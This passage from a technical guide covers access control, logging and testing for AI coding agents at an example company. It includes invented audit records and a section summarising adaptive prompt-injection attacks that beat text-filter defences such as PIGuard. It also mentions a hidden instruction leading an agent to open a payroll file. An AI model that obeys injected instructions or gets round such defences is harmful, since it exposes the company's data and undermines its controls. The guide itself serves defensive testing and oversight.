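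A developer can also switch off some of Claude Code's exports unless managed settings lock the exporter for each kind of data. Records from the launcher, gateway and tool server are more trustworthy because neither developers nor agents control those programs. Administrators do control them, so the company stores the records where administrators can't edit them. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, likewise count insiders with log access among possible attackers and recommend separating duties.

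### Three records that show a problem

These invented records show three different faults at the example company:

| Field | Silent substitution | Missed source | Widened scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | Coder 31 | Reader 40 | Coder 52 |
| Parent | Orchestrator 12 | Orchestrator 15 | Orchestrator 19 |
| Requested model | Opus 5 | None | Sonnet 5 |
| Resolved model | Opus 5 | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5 |
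| Served model | Sonnet 5 | None | Sonnet 5 |
| Routing source | Start argument | Unknown | Start argument |
| Upstream provider | Bedrock | None | Bedrock |
| Employee's request covers | Shop repository | Tickets | Shop repository |
| Worker's scope | `checkout` folder | Tickets | Shop and payments repositories |
| Decision | Allow | Refuse | Allow |

Coder 31 requested Opus 5, but Sonnet 5 answered. The coder is allowed to use both models, so no list blocked the switch, but the developer should have received a notice. The gateway had requested Opus 5, so the likely cause is a fallback missing from the inventory. Anthropic's API can also switch models before it answers. In Claude Code's refusal log, the field `server_fallback_hop` is true if the API has already retried a flagged request on another model.

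Reader 40 sent a request to Haiku 4.5, although nothing in the inventory had selected that model. The gateway refused the request, but something on the machine can choose a model without the company knowing. It may be a hook that runs its own small agent, since hooks can name a model and aren't on Anthropic's list of places where the allowlist applies. The company should still find the source, because it could later name a model on the reader's list.

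Coder 52 could edit the payments repository, which the employee's request didn't cover. The launcher must have calculated the scope wrongly, perhaps by combining two lists instead of keeping only the items on both.

Software can automatically raise an alert when the resolved and served models differ without a matching fallback record, when the routing source is unknown, or when a worker's scope contains something that the request doesn't.

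### What a clean result proves

Suppose the company runs a test 300 times and sees no violations. If each attempt has a probability *p* of causing a violation, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing none is:

**(1 − p)³⁰⁰**

At *p* = 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. If the true rate were 1% or higher, a clean result would therefore happen less than 5% of the time. The company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. A quick approximation for other numbers of clean trials is 3 ÷ *n*:

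| Independent trials without a violation | The true rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The company's agents make 1,200 tool calls a day, so a violation rate just under the 1% limit would still mean nearly 12 violations a day. A single violation in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%.

The calculation is useful for testing a model, which can respond differently to the same text, but it adds little when testing a fixed rule. If the gateway refuses the deployer's key for Haiku 5.5 once, sending the identical request another 299 times shows almost nothing new. It is better to test a fixed rule on every case than to repeat one case, and the plan covers all 48 pairs of agents and tools.

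The calculation is also valid only if future requests resemble the tested ones. Attackers, however, look for requests that work and reuse them, and a 1% average could include one wording that succeeds every time.

### Testing with an attacker who adapts

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, measured how much difference such an attacker makes. They tested ten defences against prompt injection, first with AgentDojo's fixed attack and then with attacks written for each defended agent. A language model studied which earlier attempts had worked, guessed what kind of defence was running and wrote a new attempt. It had six rounds for each target and saw only whether an attack succeeded. These are some of the results with GPT-4o mini as the agent's model:

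| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters text | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Filters text | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filters text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Restricts tool calls and checks instructions with a model | 2.6% | 6.4% |

A company that had tested PIGuard with only the fixed attack would have recorded a perfect result. Of the five defences that nearly stopped the fixed attack, only Progent, which restricts tool calls, gave attackers no real gain from adapting, although 7.7% of adaptive attacks still succeeded. This supports the company's decision to rely on restricting actions, because a filter has to recognise hostile text however the attacker words it.

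Attack success also depended on how fully the user specified the task. With PIGuard, adaptive attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user specified the whole task, and 54.2% when the user left the action to outside text, as in "do all the tasks on my TODO list". "Fix the bug in this ticket" also leaves much of the action to outside text, so the company should test with realistic tickets instead of precise instructions.

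A defence can also look good because the attack is weak. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so every defence seemed to work. Testers should first run each attack on a copy of the system with the restriction switched off, to check that the attack works.

Passing one adaptive test doesn't guarantee passing a harder one. *PromptArmor* (2025), which describes a defence that uses a language model to screen text, reports consistently low success rates for attacks by AgentVigil, an adaptive method. Ma and colleagues didn't test that defence, but their own attacks outperformed AgentVigil's against nearly every defence they did test. According to their summary of *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the strongest attackers, who know the defence and can inspect the model's internals, succeeded more than 90% of the time against many published defences.

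The example company gives a tester the complete policy, a copy of the system and a week to cause any of the 95 forbidden outcomes by filing tickets. If the tester succeeds, even after hundreds of attempts, the software has a fault that somebody must fix. The tester also looks for harm that the policy allows, such as a bad edit in the `checkout` folder. Those results show how much the company still depends on its models and its developers' reviews.

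### A staged start

A new policy will probably block some legitimate work, because nobody remembers every file and tool that a task needs. The company can find most of these mistakes by recording violations before it starts blocking them, as Microsoft's audit setting for model deployments does. The gateway and tool server are good places to record violations, because they receive the requests and the company controls them.

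1. **Record.** For two weeks, the software logs each request that it would have refused and lets it through. If 2% of the 1,200 daily calls break the policy, ten working days produce about 240 records.
2. **Correct.** An administrator groups the records by worker and resource and decides whether each group shows a missing permission, a badly configured agent or a real violation.
3. **Enforce.** The company turns on blocking for one machine, then one team, then everyone. Anthropic also advises checking managed settings on one machine before deploying them more widely.

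A person has to be able to explain why the worker needs each new permission. The lists shouldn't simply copy what the agents did while the company was recording, because if a hidden instruction got the reader to open a payroll file in the first week, a list built from the log would keep permitting that.

Recording alone gives no protection, so the deployer agent's restrictions are enforced from the first day. This is workable because the deployer makes few requests, and an employee can release a build by hand if the policy wrongly blocks one. The company's existing blocks also stay in place. Restrictions are enforced next on the reader, because its three tools are easy to list, and last on the coder.

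### What to measure afterwards

| Measure | How to calculate it | What a high value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Refused legitimate requests | Refusals that a person judged wrong ÷ all legitimate requests | The lists are too narrow |
| Substitutions | Answers from a model other than the requested one ÷ all answers | An outage, an old model name or a missed fallback |
| Unused permissions | Permissions with no use in 90 days ÷ all permissions | The lists are too wide |
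| Time to revoke access | Time from the change until the last request that still succeeds | Software is keeping an old copy of the policy |

The first and third measures work best together. An administrator can eliminate refusals by permitting everything, but that raises the share of unused permissions. The administrator should question any of the company's 19 permitted combinations of agent, model and tool that nobody has used for three months. Some are for emergencies and should stay, with a note explaining why.

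The substitution rate needs to be calculated separately for each worker. The reader makes far more requests than the deployer, so a company-wide rate of 0.5% could hide a deployer that often runs on the wrong model.

The time to revoke access depends on which control the administrator uses. Anthropic gives about a minute for a change to an organisation's model restrictions to reach new requests, though the model menu doesn't change until the next session. Claude Code's managed settings vary more:

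| How the company delivers settings | When a running session picks up most changes |
|---|---|
| File on the machine | When the file changes |
| Device-management software | At the next check, every 30 minutes |
| Anthropic's servers | At the next check, every hour |

Some changes take longer to apply. Claude Code reads the minimum version only when a session starts, so raising it doesn't stop an old version that's already running. Certain changes from Anthropic's servers, including new hooks, wait until the developer accepts them in an interactive session.

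Anthropic's one-minute figure doesn't apply to the example company, which gets its models through Bedrock, so the company has to measure how long its own revocations take to work. A test worker makes a harmless request every five seconds while an administrator withdraws the worker's model at Bedrock, and the log shows when the last request succeeded. The tester then repeats the test for the gateway key and the worker's scope. If the tool server reads a scope only when the worker starts, a coder could keep its permissions for up to an hour after somebody revokes them.
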